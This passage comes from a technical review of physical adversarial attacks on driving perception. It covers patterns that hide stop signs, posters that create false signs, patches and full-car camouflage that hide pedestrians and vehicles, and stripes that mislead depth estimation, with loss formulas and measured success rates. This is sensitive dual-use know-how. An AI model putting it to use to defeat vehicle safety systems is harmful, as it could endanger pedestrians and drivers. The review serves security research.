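| C2, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, and both hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. One used an RP2 pattern designed on Faster R-CNN, and the other used a pattern designed on YOLO v5 with Zhao and colleagues' method. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research networks.

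Those published rates did not predict which attacks would work on the cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but the version designed on Faster R-CNN hid the stop sign from C2 every time. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest rate, 89.8%, and failed on every car.

With only three runs per combination, a pattern that works on half of all drives would still fail every run one time in eight. A single failed combination is therefore weak evidence, but twenty-eight failed combinations are much stronger evidence that these patterns rarely work on such cars.

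The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales by the five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands, and a manufacturer may use different cameras and software in different models.

### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every run, even after the longest wait. Ordinary tracking software typically retains an object for less than three seconds after losing sight of it, but these cars appear to store the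 sign's type and location until they have passed that location.

Remembering signs does not seem to be the main reason cars resisted the attacks. If it were, C1, which did not remember signs, should have been the easiest car to attack, but it resisted every attack. C2 did remember signs and was the only car that the hiding patterns fooled. Memory could still explain why C3 and C4 resisted every attack, because if a car can store a sign in one second, a pattern that fails for one second fails altogether.

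C2's results with the two signs also support this. It kept both the stop sign and the speed limit sign in memory, yet two patterns hid the stop sign and none hid the speed limit sign. The difference must come from something other than memory, such as how well the car's network recognises each type of sign or how well each pattern transfers to that network.

The scoring may have worked against the attacks on C1. An attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it. If a brief display was enough, C1 had many chances to display the sign, even without memory. To separate the effect of memory from that of the network's strength, researchers would need to know what each car detects in each frame.

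Weak transfer could account for many of the failures by itself. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the three attacks on six other research networks, the patterns hid a stop sign in only 39% of frames on average. Production networks may differ from these even more, because manufacturers train them on their own images for their own cameras. Poor copies of the attacks are a less likely cause. The team had to rebuild all three methods because the original researchers had not published their code, but its versions came close to or exceeded the published success rates under the original conditions.

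The team has no firm explanation for C2's weakness. It suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, which would make it slower to report a doubtful sign, or that the car may use an older network because new designs take years to reach production.

Map data cannot explain the failures either. Some cars might use maps to locate signs, but no map would include temporary signs on a parking roof. The researchers also found no mention of map data for sign recognition on the tested brands' websites or in their manuals. On a public road, a car that does use a map could still get a stop sign's location from it when the camera misses the sign.

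The low speed probably made the sign harder to hide. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away has about 13 seconds to read it at 5 mph, but only about two at 30 mph. If a pattern had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the other seconds, it would hide the sign for the whole approach in about 25% of drives at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. Some of the failed patterns might therefore work at normal speeds.

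Speed also weakens one of the arguments for the memory explanation. Wang, Xie and colleagues used a formula that accounts for memory to predict how often the attacks would hide a sign from the six research networks over a whole approach. They predicted 12.6% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, which they consider similar to the 6.67% they found on real cars. But the formula would give a lower figure at 5 mph, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

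### Earlier successes against single cars

The first successful attack on a production car's sign recognition came several years earlier. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) printed complete speed limit signs with faint grey patterns that look like wear or sun damage. They placed the signs around a test track in Israel and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap.

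The researchers chose these signs from about 1,500 candidates, which they displayed on a television screen and photographed from different angles. They ran the photographs through a classifier that they had not used in the design. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it classified the original sign correctly. From these, the researchers chose a smaller set to print, partly by how visible the patterns were. The 40% is therefore the success rate of the most promising signs, while Wang, Xie and colleagues tested one pattern for each combination of attack, design network and sign.

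The two studies also counted success differently. Morgulis and colleagues wanted the car to read a wrong speed limit, so they counted an attack as a failure if the car did not react to the sign at all. Wang, Xie and colleagues would have counted the same result as a success. Some altered signs unexpectedly made the car's recognition system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success.

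An attacker who wants a sign misread may not have to fool the car as consistently as one who wants to hide it. If the car stores its sign readings and replaces earlier ones with later ones, a false speed limit only has to appear in the last part of the approach. If it keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, where the pattern appears small.

Jia and colleagues also fooled a 2021 production car that recognises only speed limits. It failed to display the 40 km/h limit after passing signs with two of their patterns, one meant to hide the sign and one meant to make the car misread it. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues, Jia's team tested each pattern on the car only once. Wang's team tried their own version of the hiding attack on four cars and it failed on all of them, so the earlier success may depend on the particular car.

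### Making a false sign appear

A newer test of appearing attacks on production cars had a very different result. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They tested posters for two types of sign, in different positions, on the recognition systems of two leading car brands, and the attack succeeded in 97% of cases.

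A poster counts as an attack only if people do not see a traffic sign in it. This is hard to achieve because an image generator prompted for something like a stop sign often adds the word "STOP". In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants recognised the images from an earlier generator-based method as ordinary traffic signs. The team's method therefore removes the wording and other familiar features from the description that guides the generator, and rewards images that match the rest of the description, such as a ghost painted on a red shape.

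The posters also transferred well between research networks. Ma and colleagues designed them on YOLO v5 and filmed a printed one, 60 centimetres square, on a sunny day from distances of up to 30 metres. Six other detectors reported a stop sign in 64% to 100% of frames. In a digital comparison, an older pattern by Zhao and colleagues, also designed to make detectors report an object that isn't there, worked 98.6% of the time on the network it was designed on but at most 20.4% of the time on seven others. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, because adjusting individual pixels can produce a pattern that relies on the peculiarities of a single network.

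The false stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sunshine but 48% at night, while the false 5 km/h sign worked in over 96% in all conditions. Even 48% could be enough to fool a car that stores a sign after detecting it briefly.

The difference between 97% for appearing attacks and 6.67% for hiding attacks is consistent with the effect of memory, which helps appearing attacks and hinders hiding attacks. However, the two figures are not directly comparable because Ma and colleagues used a newer method that transfers better. A fair test would use hiding and appearing patterns from the same method on the same cars, at normal driving speeds.

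## Detecting vehicles and people

A detector has to keep finding pedestrians and vehicles because they move, whereas a car can store the position of a stop sign. Tracking software can make up for only short gaps in detection, so a pattern that hid a person or vehicle for a few seconds could be more dangerous than one that hides a sign. Researchers have designed such patterns for pedestrians and for whole cars. Many work on research detectors, but the usual metrics overstate how well they would work on a road.

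### Why every overlapping box matters

A YOLO-type detector gives each candidate box an objectness score, for containing any object, and a score for each class. It multiplies the objectness score by the highest class score to get the box's confidence. Suppose the best box around a van has an objectness of 0.95 and a vehicle score of 0.97, which gives a confidence of 0.92. Two slightly shifted boxes on the same van have confidences of 0.85 and 0.60. If the reporting threshold is 0.5, all three pass. To avoid reporting the van three times, the detector applies *non-maximum suppression*, which keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount.

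Lowering only the best score therefore does not hide the van. If that box drops to 0.30, the detector discards it and keeps the 0.85 box, which it would otherwise have removed as a duplicate. The van disappears only when all three boxes score below 0.5.

The attacker's loss has to take this into account. A common choice is to minimise the highest objectness score among the candidates, so that the search always works on the strongest remaining box. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, instead collect every box whose overlap with the target vehicle exceeds 30% of the area the two cover together. They include boxes of every class, since a van that the detector reports as a bus is still an obstacle. They then minimise a single term:

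L = ( log Σ exp(Sᵢ) )²

Here Sᵢ is the confidence of box i. A box with confidence 0.9 has about 2.2 times as much influence on the search as one with confidence 0.1, so the search concentrates on the boxes with the highest confidence without ignoring the rest.

Lowering the scores can still leave a box around part of a person. Cao and colleagues try to prevent this with a method, P3A, that takes the ten highest-scoring person boxes, multiplies each one's confidence by its overlap with the largest person in the image, and reduces the largest product. When they reduced overlap alone, it fell to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high enough for the detector to report the person. P3A still sometimes leaves one box on the head and another on the patch and legs, perhaps because the pattern resembles a second head.

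### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

YOLO and SSD are one-stage detectors, in which a single network predicts boxes and scores for every position on a grid laid over the image. Faster R-CNN has two stages. The first proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region and adjusts its box. An attacker can keep the first stage from proposing a person or make the second classify the proposal as background.

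Transformer detectors such as DETR and its faster variant RT-DETR have a fixed number of output slots, typically a few hundred. Each slot can use information from the whole image. Engineers train the network so that only one slot detects each object, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression. To hide an object, the attacker still has to keep every slot from detecting it.

These differences are a poor guide to how well a detector withstands a patch. Cao and colleagues designed patches using the one-stage network YOLO v2 and pasted them digitally onto every person in one set of everyday photographs and seven sets of driving images. The table gives the share of images in which at least one person had no box touching them. The team based P3A on an earlier method, T-SEA.

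| Detector | Type | Random pattern | T-SEA | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v4 | one-stage | 18.2% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLO v4-tiny | one-stage | 23.1% | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| YOLO v5 | one-stage | 22.1% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| SSD | one-stage | 18.2% | 35.2% | 49.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | 23.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| RT-DETRv2 | transformer | not reported | 33.4% | 42.2% |

With P3A, the two-stage and transformer detectors fall between the strongest and weakest one-stage networks. YOLO v4 and its reduced version, YOLO v4-tiny, differ by 19 points although they share a design. The detectors also differ in size, training data and age, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of detector type.

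In this research, "transformer" can also describe a detector's first layers, which extract features from the image. Liu and colleagues compare detectors that use transformers for these layers with detectors that use older convolutional networks. Several of the transformer networks feed their features into an ordinary two-stage or one-stage output. The team's camouflage worked about equally well on both groups (80% and 82%), which suggests that a transformer in this position offers little protection.

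### How much of the effect comes from the pattern

The random patterns in the table, which serve as a control, made the detectors miss at least one person in 18% to 23% of images. Even a random patch covers part of the body, and a distant pedestrian may already have been close to the reporting threshold. Against Faster R-CNN, the T-SEA patch did only three percentage points better than a random one.

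The same patch looks much more effective when measured by average precision. Faster R-CNN scored 82.5% with a random pattern and 53.4% with T-SEA, a drop of 29 points. Most of that drop must come from shifted, split or surplus boxes, because the patch hardly increased the share of images in which a person went completely undetected.

The two measures can rank attacks in opposite order. On a set of everyday photographs, P3A patches designed on YOLO v5 lowered average precision to 34%, compared with 56% for T-SEA patches designed on the same model. But at least one person went undetected in 28% of the images with T-SEA patches, compared with 22% of those with P3A patches.

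Cao and colleagues defend their strict count by citing a US rule on automatic emergency braking that requires cars to pass every pedestrian test. However, they count a person on the pavement the same way as one in the car's path.

The effect of camera resolution is also hard to judge. The team expected patches to do worse on high-resolution driving images, so they placed about half of their training photographs in a larger blank frame, 1,920 pixels square, to make the people take up less of the image.

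A P3A patch designed on YOLO v2 was more effective on driving images than on everyday photographs by one reported measure, but less effective by another. It made other detectors miss at least one person in 48% of driving images, compared with 28% and 32% of images in two photograph sets. However, it lowered average precision only to 37% on driving images, compared with about 21% on the photographs.

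A likely explanation is that detectors easily miss small, distant people, with or without a good patch. Resolution alone does not explain the results, because the success rate did not rise steadily with image width. Among the driving datasets, it was about 38% at 1,234 pixels, 56% for one set at 1,600 and 45% at 1,920. A random-pattern result for each dataset would show how much the optimised pattern adds, but the published random-pattern result is an average over all the datasets.

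Software that looks for patches has trouble with small ones too. Cao and colleagues tested NAPGuard, which locates patches in an image. Its average precision was 99% on photographs like those its developers had used for training, but 43% to 58% on driving images. PAD, another defence, tries to find the patch and paint it black. On one driving dataset, the attack's success rate rose from 38% to 51% when PAD was switched on. PAD often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and sometimes blacked out buildings instead.

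### A pedestrian in front of a moving car

A patch on a person also has to work despite movement and folds in clothing. In 2020, Xu and colleagues designed one of the first T-shirts patterned to evade detection, which hid its wearer from YOLO v2 in 57% of video frames. When Cao and colleagues included this attack in their digital comparison, YOLO v2 missed at least one person in 24% of images, compared with 16% for a random pattern. The two tests measure different things, but a good result in a video of one shirt doesn't guarantee a strong effect on street images.

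In their own physical test, they printed a P3A patch on A4 paper and fixed it to a pedestrian's chest. The pedestrian stood still, facing a car that approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h, while a phone inside the car filmed at 30 frames per second. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, YOLO v4-tiny lost the pedestrian at about four metres and did not find them again before the car reached them. The gap lasted 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds. Patches from three earlier methods produced gaps of 5 to 12 frames.

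At 7 km/h, the car covers only about 4.5 metres during the 2.3-second gap. This was the longest gap in the recording, so the detector must have found the pedestrian at least occasionally between 20 and 5 metres. At 30 mph, a car covers the last four metres in 0.3 seconds and needs roughly 13 metres to brake to a stop, so it would have to start braking well before the patch took effect. The result is more relevant to a car that is pulling away or moving slowly through a car park with someone directly in front of it.

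The sheet's size explains much of this. At 20 metres, it looks one-fifth as wide as it does at four. A larger pattern might work from further away, but the test covers only one pedestrian, one pose and a phone camera, and the reported gap comes from one small detector.

### Attacking several detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses can optimise one pattern on several networks and hope that it exploits weaknesses they share. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues did this with YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026). Their method, AdvAD, places the patch at the centre of each object and minimises a weighted sum of the networks' losses. It adjusts the weights during the search so that the network with the larger loss does not dominate. It also blanks out random parts of the patch,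 which spreads the effect over the whole pattern.

SSD was the only detector tested but not used in the final design. On everyday photographs, its average precision was 52% with plain white patches and 32% with AdvAD. An older patch designed on YOLO v5 alone reduced it to 37%, which is about three-quarters of AdvAD's reduction relative to white patches.

The team also tried other combinations of networks, which show more fully how attacks transfer. In the table, lower precision means a stronger attack, and an asterisk marks a detector that the researchers left out of the design.

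| Networks used in the design | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9%* | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2%* | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1%* |
| All three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

A patch designed without one of the detectors was only one to five points less effective against that detector than the patch designed on all three. Including a detector did not always help, however. The patch designed on YOLO v5 and SSD was very effective against SSD but less effective against YOLO v5 than the patch designed without YOLO v5. The search had apparently favoured SSD at the expense of YOLO v5. Adjusting the weights is meant to prevent this, but in the final combination it improved the result by less than half a point on each detector.

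AdvAD's results are weak evidence about attacks on the road because they measure average precision over all types of object, in everyday photographs reduced to 416 by 416 pixels. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on the flat rear and side panels of trucks in a driving simulator and filmed printed patches outdoors. They show examples of missed vehicles from both tests but give no success rates.

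### Covering a whole vehicle

A flat patch needs little more than a printer and a surface that faces the camera. This may be enough on the back of a van, because a following car sees it from almost the same direction the whole time. If the van turns or crosses a junction, the patch becomes narrower in the image or disappears behind the bodywork. Camouflage over the whole vehicle puts some of the pattern in view from every side, but it requires a 3D model of the vehicle and a full wrap, and it makes the vehicle very conspicuous.

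Designing a pattern for a car body is also harder. Software can paste a flat patch into a photograph with simple geometry, but a car body is curved, some of its parts block others from view, and each panel reflects light differently. Researchers therefore use a renderer, a program that calculates a picture from the car's 3D shape and surface pattern, the camera position and the lighting.

The search also needs gradients, but an ordinary renderer produces abrupt changes. For example, as the car's edge shifts slightly, a pixel there may stay the same and then switch completely from car to background, which leaves no useful gradient. A *differentiable renderer* makes these transitions gradual, so the gradient can pass from the detector's output back through the picture to the pattern on the 3D surface.

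Liu and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with first using this technique against object detectors. In Liu and colleagues' version, the software renders the patterned car into a street scene from the CARLA driving simulator, runs the detectors on the image, adjusts the pattern and repeats with another view. The adjustments lower the detectors' confidence in their boxes and also weaken and even out the features they extract from the area of the car. When the software didn't target these features, the success rate on networks with convolutional feature extractors fell from 82% to 69%.

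The search smooths the pattern because fine details would be lost at a distance. When the camera faces the front of the car, the detectors provide no information about the rear, but the smoothing would still gradually erase the useful pattern there. The software therefore changes only the parts visible in the current view. Like AdvAD, it also hides random parts of the pattern during the search.

The researchers designed the camouflage against four detectors in 60 simulated locations and tested it in 20 others, each in four kinds of light. They varied the camera's distance from 5 to 40 metres in steps of five, its direction in 36 steps around the car and its elevation angle from 0 to 50 degrees. They counted an attack as successful if a detector's confidence in the vehicle fell below 50%. The success rate was 77% on the four detectors used in the design and about 80% on the other detectors.

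That measure can overstate the attack's success. A detector that finds the car with 45% confidence counts as fooled, although driving software with a threshold of 25% would still register an obstacle. A version of the camouflage designed on two other detectors also reduced average precision from 90% to 22% on Cascade R-CNN, a two-stage detector, and from 81% to 17% on a version of DINO, a transformer detector.

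The camouflage worked best on views of the front, the rear and the roof from above. It was weaker from the side at ground level, where older patterns lost much more of their effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the larger unpatterned area visible from the side. The older methods had also concentrated their effect on the front and rear. The weakness hardly matters for hiding a lead vehicle, but it would make a car crossing a junction easier to detect. The average over all angles also includes steep views from above, which are suited to surveillance cameras and drones but rare for a car's camera.

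A pattern designed on a single detector often fails on others, which adds to the difficulties of distance and angle. Earlier camouflage designed on YOLO v3 or Swin-T kept some effect on those networks and closely related ones, but was much weaker on different designs. The team's own single-network versions had the same problem, even with the better renderer.

Choosing the right mix of networks helped more than adding more of them. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the detectors' gradients were and picked detectors that would change the pattern in different ways. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, which are very similar, worked much worse as a pair than two dissimilar networks. Going from two to four networks improved transfer, but a fifth added almost nothing. Unlike AdvAD, the method gives extra weight to the detectors that are hardest to fool. It can also include depth estimation or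 segmentation networks.

The physical test used a 1:18 scale model car with the pattern printed on matt film. Success rates were about ten percentage points lower than in simulation, at between 66% and 73%, which is still high for a physical test. But a model car in front of a camera doesn't reproduce the haze, reflections and motion blur that affect a full-size car 40 metres away.

### A wrapped Toyota and a roadside camera

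In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who runs the noRecognition project, and the car channel Donut Media tested one of his patterns at full size. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with it and drove the car past a camera made by Flock, whose roadside cameras read number plates for police and other customers. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective. He also said that his system, which generates patterns and improves them by trial and error, had defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. Fast Company Middle East (2026) reported that the patterns were developed through 31.7 million tests, all of them digital.

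Donut Media's video of the test, released weeks later, showed a more mixed result. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera's software was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said the camera takes a photograph only when that confidence is above 75%. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows.

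The failure with uncovered windows fits the weakness that Liu and colleagues found from the side, where more of the car has no pattern. Carscoops also reports that the cameras use details such as wheels and heat signature, which a printed pattern does little to change. The final success is harder to interpret because covering the windows added more of the pattern but also hid one of the features that identify a car. Testing a plain, single-colour wrap that also covered the windows would have helped to separate the two effects.

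The test is still useful evidence about transfer. It used a real car outdoors and a commercial system whose workings are secret. Patterns that had beaten 11 open detectors were not enough to fool this system, and the team had to change the car further. Sign patterns have also performed poorly against production cars.

The test is much weaker evidence about whether a car would fail to brake for the Yaris. A fixed roadside camera films each vehicle briefly as it passes, while a car behind the Yaris could follow it for minutes at changing distances and have many more chances to detect it. Lowering the detector's confidence from 90% to 70% would be enough to stop the Flock camera from taking a photograph, but driving software that accepts boxes above 50% would still report a vehicle. The test also did not measure braking, because nothing in it reacted to the camera's output.

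Because such a wrap covers the windows, it would also block the driver's view, which makes it dangerous on a moving car. Nobody needs to see out of a parked car or a trailer, so an attacker could cover every surface except perhaps the wheels and lights.

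## Estimating distance: one camera, two cameras and 3D detection

A car can detect the van ahead correctly and still hit it if its software overestimates the distance by ten metres. Printed patterns have caused errors of this size in networks that estimate distance from a single camera. A second camera lets the software calculate distance by geometry, but that calculation depends on finding the same point in both images. A pattern as simple as stripes can make the software match the wrong points.

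### Why one image is not enough

With the example camera used earlier, a van two metres wide spans 150 pixels at 20 metres, and a copy half as wide spans 150 pixels at 10 metres, so a network can't distinguish the two from the outline alone.

The object's vertical position in the image helps indicate its distance. On a flat road, a van's tyres appear 97.5 pixels below the horizon in the example camera's image when the van is 20 metres ahead, and 75 pixels below it at 26 metres. A network can learn this relationship, but small errors in image position then cause large errors in estimated distance. If a pattern had the same effect as moving the tyres up by 22.5 pixels, a van at 20 metres would seem to be at 26, and a van at 40 metres would seem to be at 74.

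In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) argue that single-camera networks depend too heavily on features that don't measure distance, such as colour, shadows and vertical position. They cite van Dijk and de Croon, who found that vertical position and texture influence the distance estimates.

The relevant cues can also lie well outside the object. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) calculated which pixels most influenced a network's distance estimates in two street scenes. For a car, these pixels were mainly on the road and a building beside it. For a road sign, they were on the pavement and the trees along the horizon.

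A patch exploits this dependence by supplying false cues, and it doesn't have to look far away to a person.

### Printed patches against one camera

Yamanaka and colleagues made what they believe were the first physical attacks on depth estimation. They optimised patches to produce an estimate of either 3 or 150 metres, whatever the real distance. They had full knowledge of the two networks they attacked, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues. The network by Lee and colleagues was among the most accurate on KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings.

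The patches worked well on Guo's network, both digitally and in print, but had less effect on Lee's. One printed patch, meant to look 150 metres away, had almost no effect on Lee's network near the bottom of the image, where it tends to estimate short distances. Near the top, the estimate was closer to the intended distance. Since the rear of a nearby vehicle is usually in the lower part of the image, a patch meant to make it seem far away has to overcome a strong cue that it is close.

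The errors also stayed close to the patch, so the estimated distance to most of a vehicle would still be correct. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) changed the attacker's objective to increase the estimated distance of the whole object, including the parts that the patch doesn't cover. The method also searches for the most effective place to put the patch and makes the pattern resemble dirt or rust.

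With the patch in the same place, the new objective raised the average depth error on a vehicle from 8.5 to 15 metres for Monodepth2, a common research network. Optimising the patch's position as well raised the error to 16.8 metres. The patch covered a ninth of the vehicle's rear, but the depth estimates for 65% of the vehicle's pixels were wrong by at least 10 metres. The error depended heavily on the patch's position, ranging from 3.2 to 15 metres across nine fixed places on the same vehicle.

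The researchers repeated the test with two other networks and two other kinds of object. The table gives the average error in metres for a patch covering about a ninth of a vehicle's rear, or a similarly small part of the other objects.

| Object | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Manydepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 16.8 | 15.2 | 6.3 |
| Pedestrian | 14.1 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Traffic barrier | 8.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

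The team pasted each object into 100 street scenes 7 metres away, which it gives as the braking distance at 25 mph. An error of 16.8 metres would make a vehicle at that distance seem about 24 metres away. The error shrank with distance but stayed above 3 metres for vehicles up to 35 metres away.

Cheng and colleagues then put a printed patch on a real car and filmed it from behind on three routes, for about four minutes in total. The average error was 7.8 metres with the patch and 0.6 metres without it. This is strong evidence of a physical effect, because the distance, light and direction of travel kept changing. However, the attackers knew the depth network, and the test didn't include a plain sticker of the same size as a control.

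### Whole cars, roadside objects and road markings

Three attacks from 2024 supplied false cues in other ways. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) optimised a small square tile and repeated it over the vehicle's entire bodywork, so the same design could fit different cars, buses and even pedestrians. Their simulated viewing conditions included rain, fog, shadow and glare.

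In simulation, this camouflage outperformed four earlier patch designs on all four networks tested. For the comparison, the team stretched the earlier patterns over the whole vehicle, where they worked less well than their original papers had reported, partly because the curved surface distorted them. On a physical model car, the new camouflage caused an error of more than 10 metres. The simulated tests covered distances of only 3 to 15 metres. A car at 30 mph travels 15 metres in 1.1 seconds, so these tests show more about slow traffic and close following than about approaching a vehicle at speed.

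Zheng, Hu and colleagues used ordinary objects, such as barrier poles, ladders or clumps of grass, instead of a printed pattern. They placed these objects where the network would confuse their perspective with that of a more distant or nearer target. The attack increased the average error by over 14 metres, and the attackers needed only to query the network and observe its depth maps. This isn't a patch attack, but it supports the idea that a change beside an object can alter the object's estimated distance.

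Earlier patches had to be on the obstacle. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Road Markings*, instead put a patch on the road surface that looks like a road marking and can affect obstacles that happen to be there. They report a mean relative shift in distance of about 1.5 across eight networks. Taken at face value, that shift would make an obstacle at 10 metres seem to be at 25. The attacker no longer needs access to a particular vehicle, but does need to paint or lay something on a public road.

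### What newer depth networks have changed

Networks have improved since these attacks, but they still rely on misleading cues. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected about 200,000 images from almost 3,000 scenes that contain illusions, such as flat artwork that looks three-dimensional. The leading methods for one camera, two cameras and multiple views all gave wrong depths. Nobody had optimised these pictures against a network, so the errors don't depend on an attacker knowing how the network works.

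A flat picture should fool a single-camera network, since it contains the same cues as an image of a real scene. It is more surprising that such a picture also fools two-camera methods, because its points still shift between the two images as points on a flat surface would. This is probably because stereo networks also learn what scenes usually look like and sometimes rely on that instead of the geometry.

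Recent attacks are no longer limited to fixed printed patterns. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) uses an image generator to create objects that mislead depth networks. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) project light onto an object and test each candidate pattern in the real scene, so they don't have to simulate the projector and camera accurately. The attack made parts of objects disappear from the depth map.

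### Why two cameras should be safer

Between the two images of a stereo system, a nearby point shifts more than a distant one. The size of this shift, the *disparity*, gives the distance:

Z = f × B / d

Here Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras (the *baseline*) and d is the disparity in pixels. Suppose two of the example cameras are 0.54 metres apart, a typical research set-up. Then f × B is 1,500 × 0.54 = 810, so a van has a disparity of 40.5 pixels at 20 metres and 20.25 pixels at 40 metres.

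This formula doesn't use the van's size, colour or position relative to the horizon. A sticker designed to look distant still shifts by 40.5 pixels, the same as the door it is stuck to. If the software matches the points correctly, the sticker can't change the calculated distance.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) partly support this argument with tests in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*. They designed a pattern for a car's whole body but rendered the car from the same viewpoint for both cameras. In a simulator with correct stereo geometry, that pattern changed the estimated depth of only 2% of the car's pixels. The share rose to 57% when they used the correct viewpoints during the design. The second camera therefore protects against patterns designed for a single viewpoint, but an attacker can design a pattern that accounts for both.

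The weak point is the matching, which *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) divides into four stages. A network first extracts features from both images. It then calculates how well each pixel matches the candidates at every possible disparity, smooths these scores using the surrounding area, and produces one disparity for each pixel. The formula converts that disparity into a distance without checking it, so a wrong disparity gives a wrong distance.

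Matching errors matter more at long range. With the example cameras, a disparity one pixel too small puts an object that is 20 metres away at 20.5 metres, but puts one that is 80 metres away at 89.

### How stripes create false matches

Suppose the back of the van has vertical stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres. At 20 metres, the pattern repeats every 7.5 pixels in each image. For a given stripe in the left image, the correct partner in the right image is 40.5 pixels away, but the neighbouring stripes look identical. Each possible match gives a different distance:

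| Match | Disparity | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two repeats too few | 25.5 pixels | 31.8 m |
| One repeat too few | 33 pixels | 24.5 m |
| Correct | 40.5 pixels | 20 m |
| One repeat too many | 48 pixels | 16.9 m |
| Two repeats too many | 55.5 pixels | 14.6 m |

If p is the width of one repeat on the real surface and n is the number of repeats by which the match is off, the estimated distance is:

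Z′ = Z × B / (B + n × p)

A positive n makes the van seem closer and a negative n makes it seem further away. The focal length cancels out, so a given mismatch produces the same proportional error at every distance, as long as the camera can still resolve the stripes.

A wrong match can even score better than the right one, because many algorithms first compare whole-pixel disparities. In the example, the correct disparity is 40.5 pixels, so neither 40 nor 41 lines the stripes up exactly, but the false disparities of 33 and 48 do. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness of stereo cameras to this kind of pixel sampling and to the calibration of the two images.

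Two things that look alike can cause a false match even without a repeating pattern. An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), shone two strong lights at a stereo camera. The software matched the glare from one with the glare from the other and reported a nearby obstacle that didn't exist.

### Making repetition work in a small patch

Stripes across a whole scene would disrupt a stereo system more easily than stripes in a small area. The border of a small patch usually has only one good match, and the smoothing stage can spread the correct disparity inwards from there. This may explain an early result in *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A patch filled with a repeated image was placed 7 metres away, and the stereo network RAFT-Stereo estimated its distance as 7.1 metres.

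Adding regular horizontal gaps between the repeats raised the estimate only to 7.2 metres, but vertical gaps raised it to 12.7 metres and a grid of both raised it to 14.1 metres. Stereo software looks for matches along the same row of the two images, so a pattern that repeats from left to right should cause more false matches than one that repeats up and down.

Xing and colleagues then optimised the gaps and the texture together. The stereo network PSMNet placed 55% of the patch's pixels several times further away than they were. The share was 92% for STTR and 97% for DeepPruner, two other stereo networks. Two older attacks, reused as patches, reached only 2% to 8%, but their designers meant them to alter whole images, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

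The digital patch measured about 0.9 by 1.3 metres at a distance of 5 metres, large enough to cover much of a car's rear. The printed version still made the networks overestimate distance, but by less than in the digital tests. The team attributes the smaller effect partly to changes in light and partly to having taken the left and right photographs separately with a phone. It also showed that the patch disrupted the depth map of an Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, from several angles. This result is more relevant to real equipment, but the team presents it mainly as example depth maps, not as error rates over a drive.

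### Why simple patterns transfer better

An attacker rarely knows which stereo network a car uses. To test how much this matters, Liu, Kuang and colleagues optimised patches on nine networks, attacking each of the four matching stages separately. They tried each patch on the other eight networks, giving 72 pairs of networks for each type of attack.

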